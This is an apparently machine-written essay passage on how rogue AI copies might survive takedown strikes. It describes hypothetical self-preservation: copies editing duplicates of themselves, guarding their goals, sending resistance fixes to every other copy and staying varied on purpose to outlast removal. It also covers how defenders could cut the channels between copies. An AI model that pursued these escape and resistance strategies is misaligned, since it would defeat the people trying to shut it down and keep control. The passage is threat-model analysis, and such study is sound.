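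Failed edits would matter most if the copies changed themselves without keeping a backup. Zhang and colleagues found that an edit had a 51.3% chance of leaving a working editor. At that rate, only about 13 or 14 of the 100 copies could still edit code after three edits each. A careful copy would edit a duplicate of itself, so a failed edit would lose it only time.

A copy might also be unwilling to change itself in ways that could alter its goals. Fine-tuning might alter them by accident, and a different model that it downloaded might not share them. The May 2026 experiments, in which Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model, are weak evidence about this reluctance because the Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights. Even if copies were reluctant, this would give defenders limited protection, because a copy can change its password or hosting company without changing its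 goals. If Boudry is right that AI systems have no lasting goals, copies wouldn't have this reluctance, but they would also have one less motive to resist a strike.

### When one change spreads to every copy

A resistant cancer cell can pass its mutation only to its descendants. If rogue copies were limited in the same way and doubled every three days, one resistant copy would take about 20 days to become 100. But a resistant copy could also send the others a file that makes them all resistant within minutes.

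Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues see a parallel in AI, where a model could predict what it needs to survive and then find and add code that provides it.

Sharing helps most when protection takes more than one change. Suppose a copy in the invented case needs both a new host and a new way of communicating, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of finding each one. Without sharing, a single copy has to find both within ten days, and the chance that any of the 100 does is about 1%. With sharing, different copies can find the two changes, and the chance that the group gets both is about 40%.

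The spread of one successful change could also make the survivors vulnerable again. If all 100 moved to the same new host, they would escape the second strike but share a weakness that a third could exploit. They would be harder to remove if ten groups each made a different change. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage that splits its members between two actions outlasts the one that commits to a single action. A capable population might see this advantage and stay varied on purpose.

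Defenders could slow this down by cutting the channels between copies, which would delay the spread of a remedy and stop the copies from combining partial ones. In the two-change example, if defenders cut every channel right after the first strike, the survivors' chance of protecting themselves would fall from 40% to 1%, even if no more copies were stopped. Cutting the channels would help much less against a remedy that one copy could find alone.
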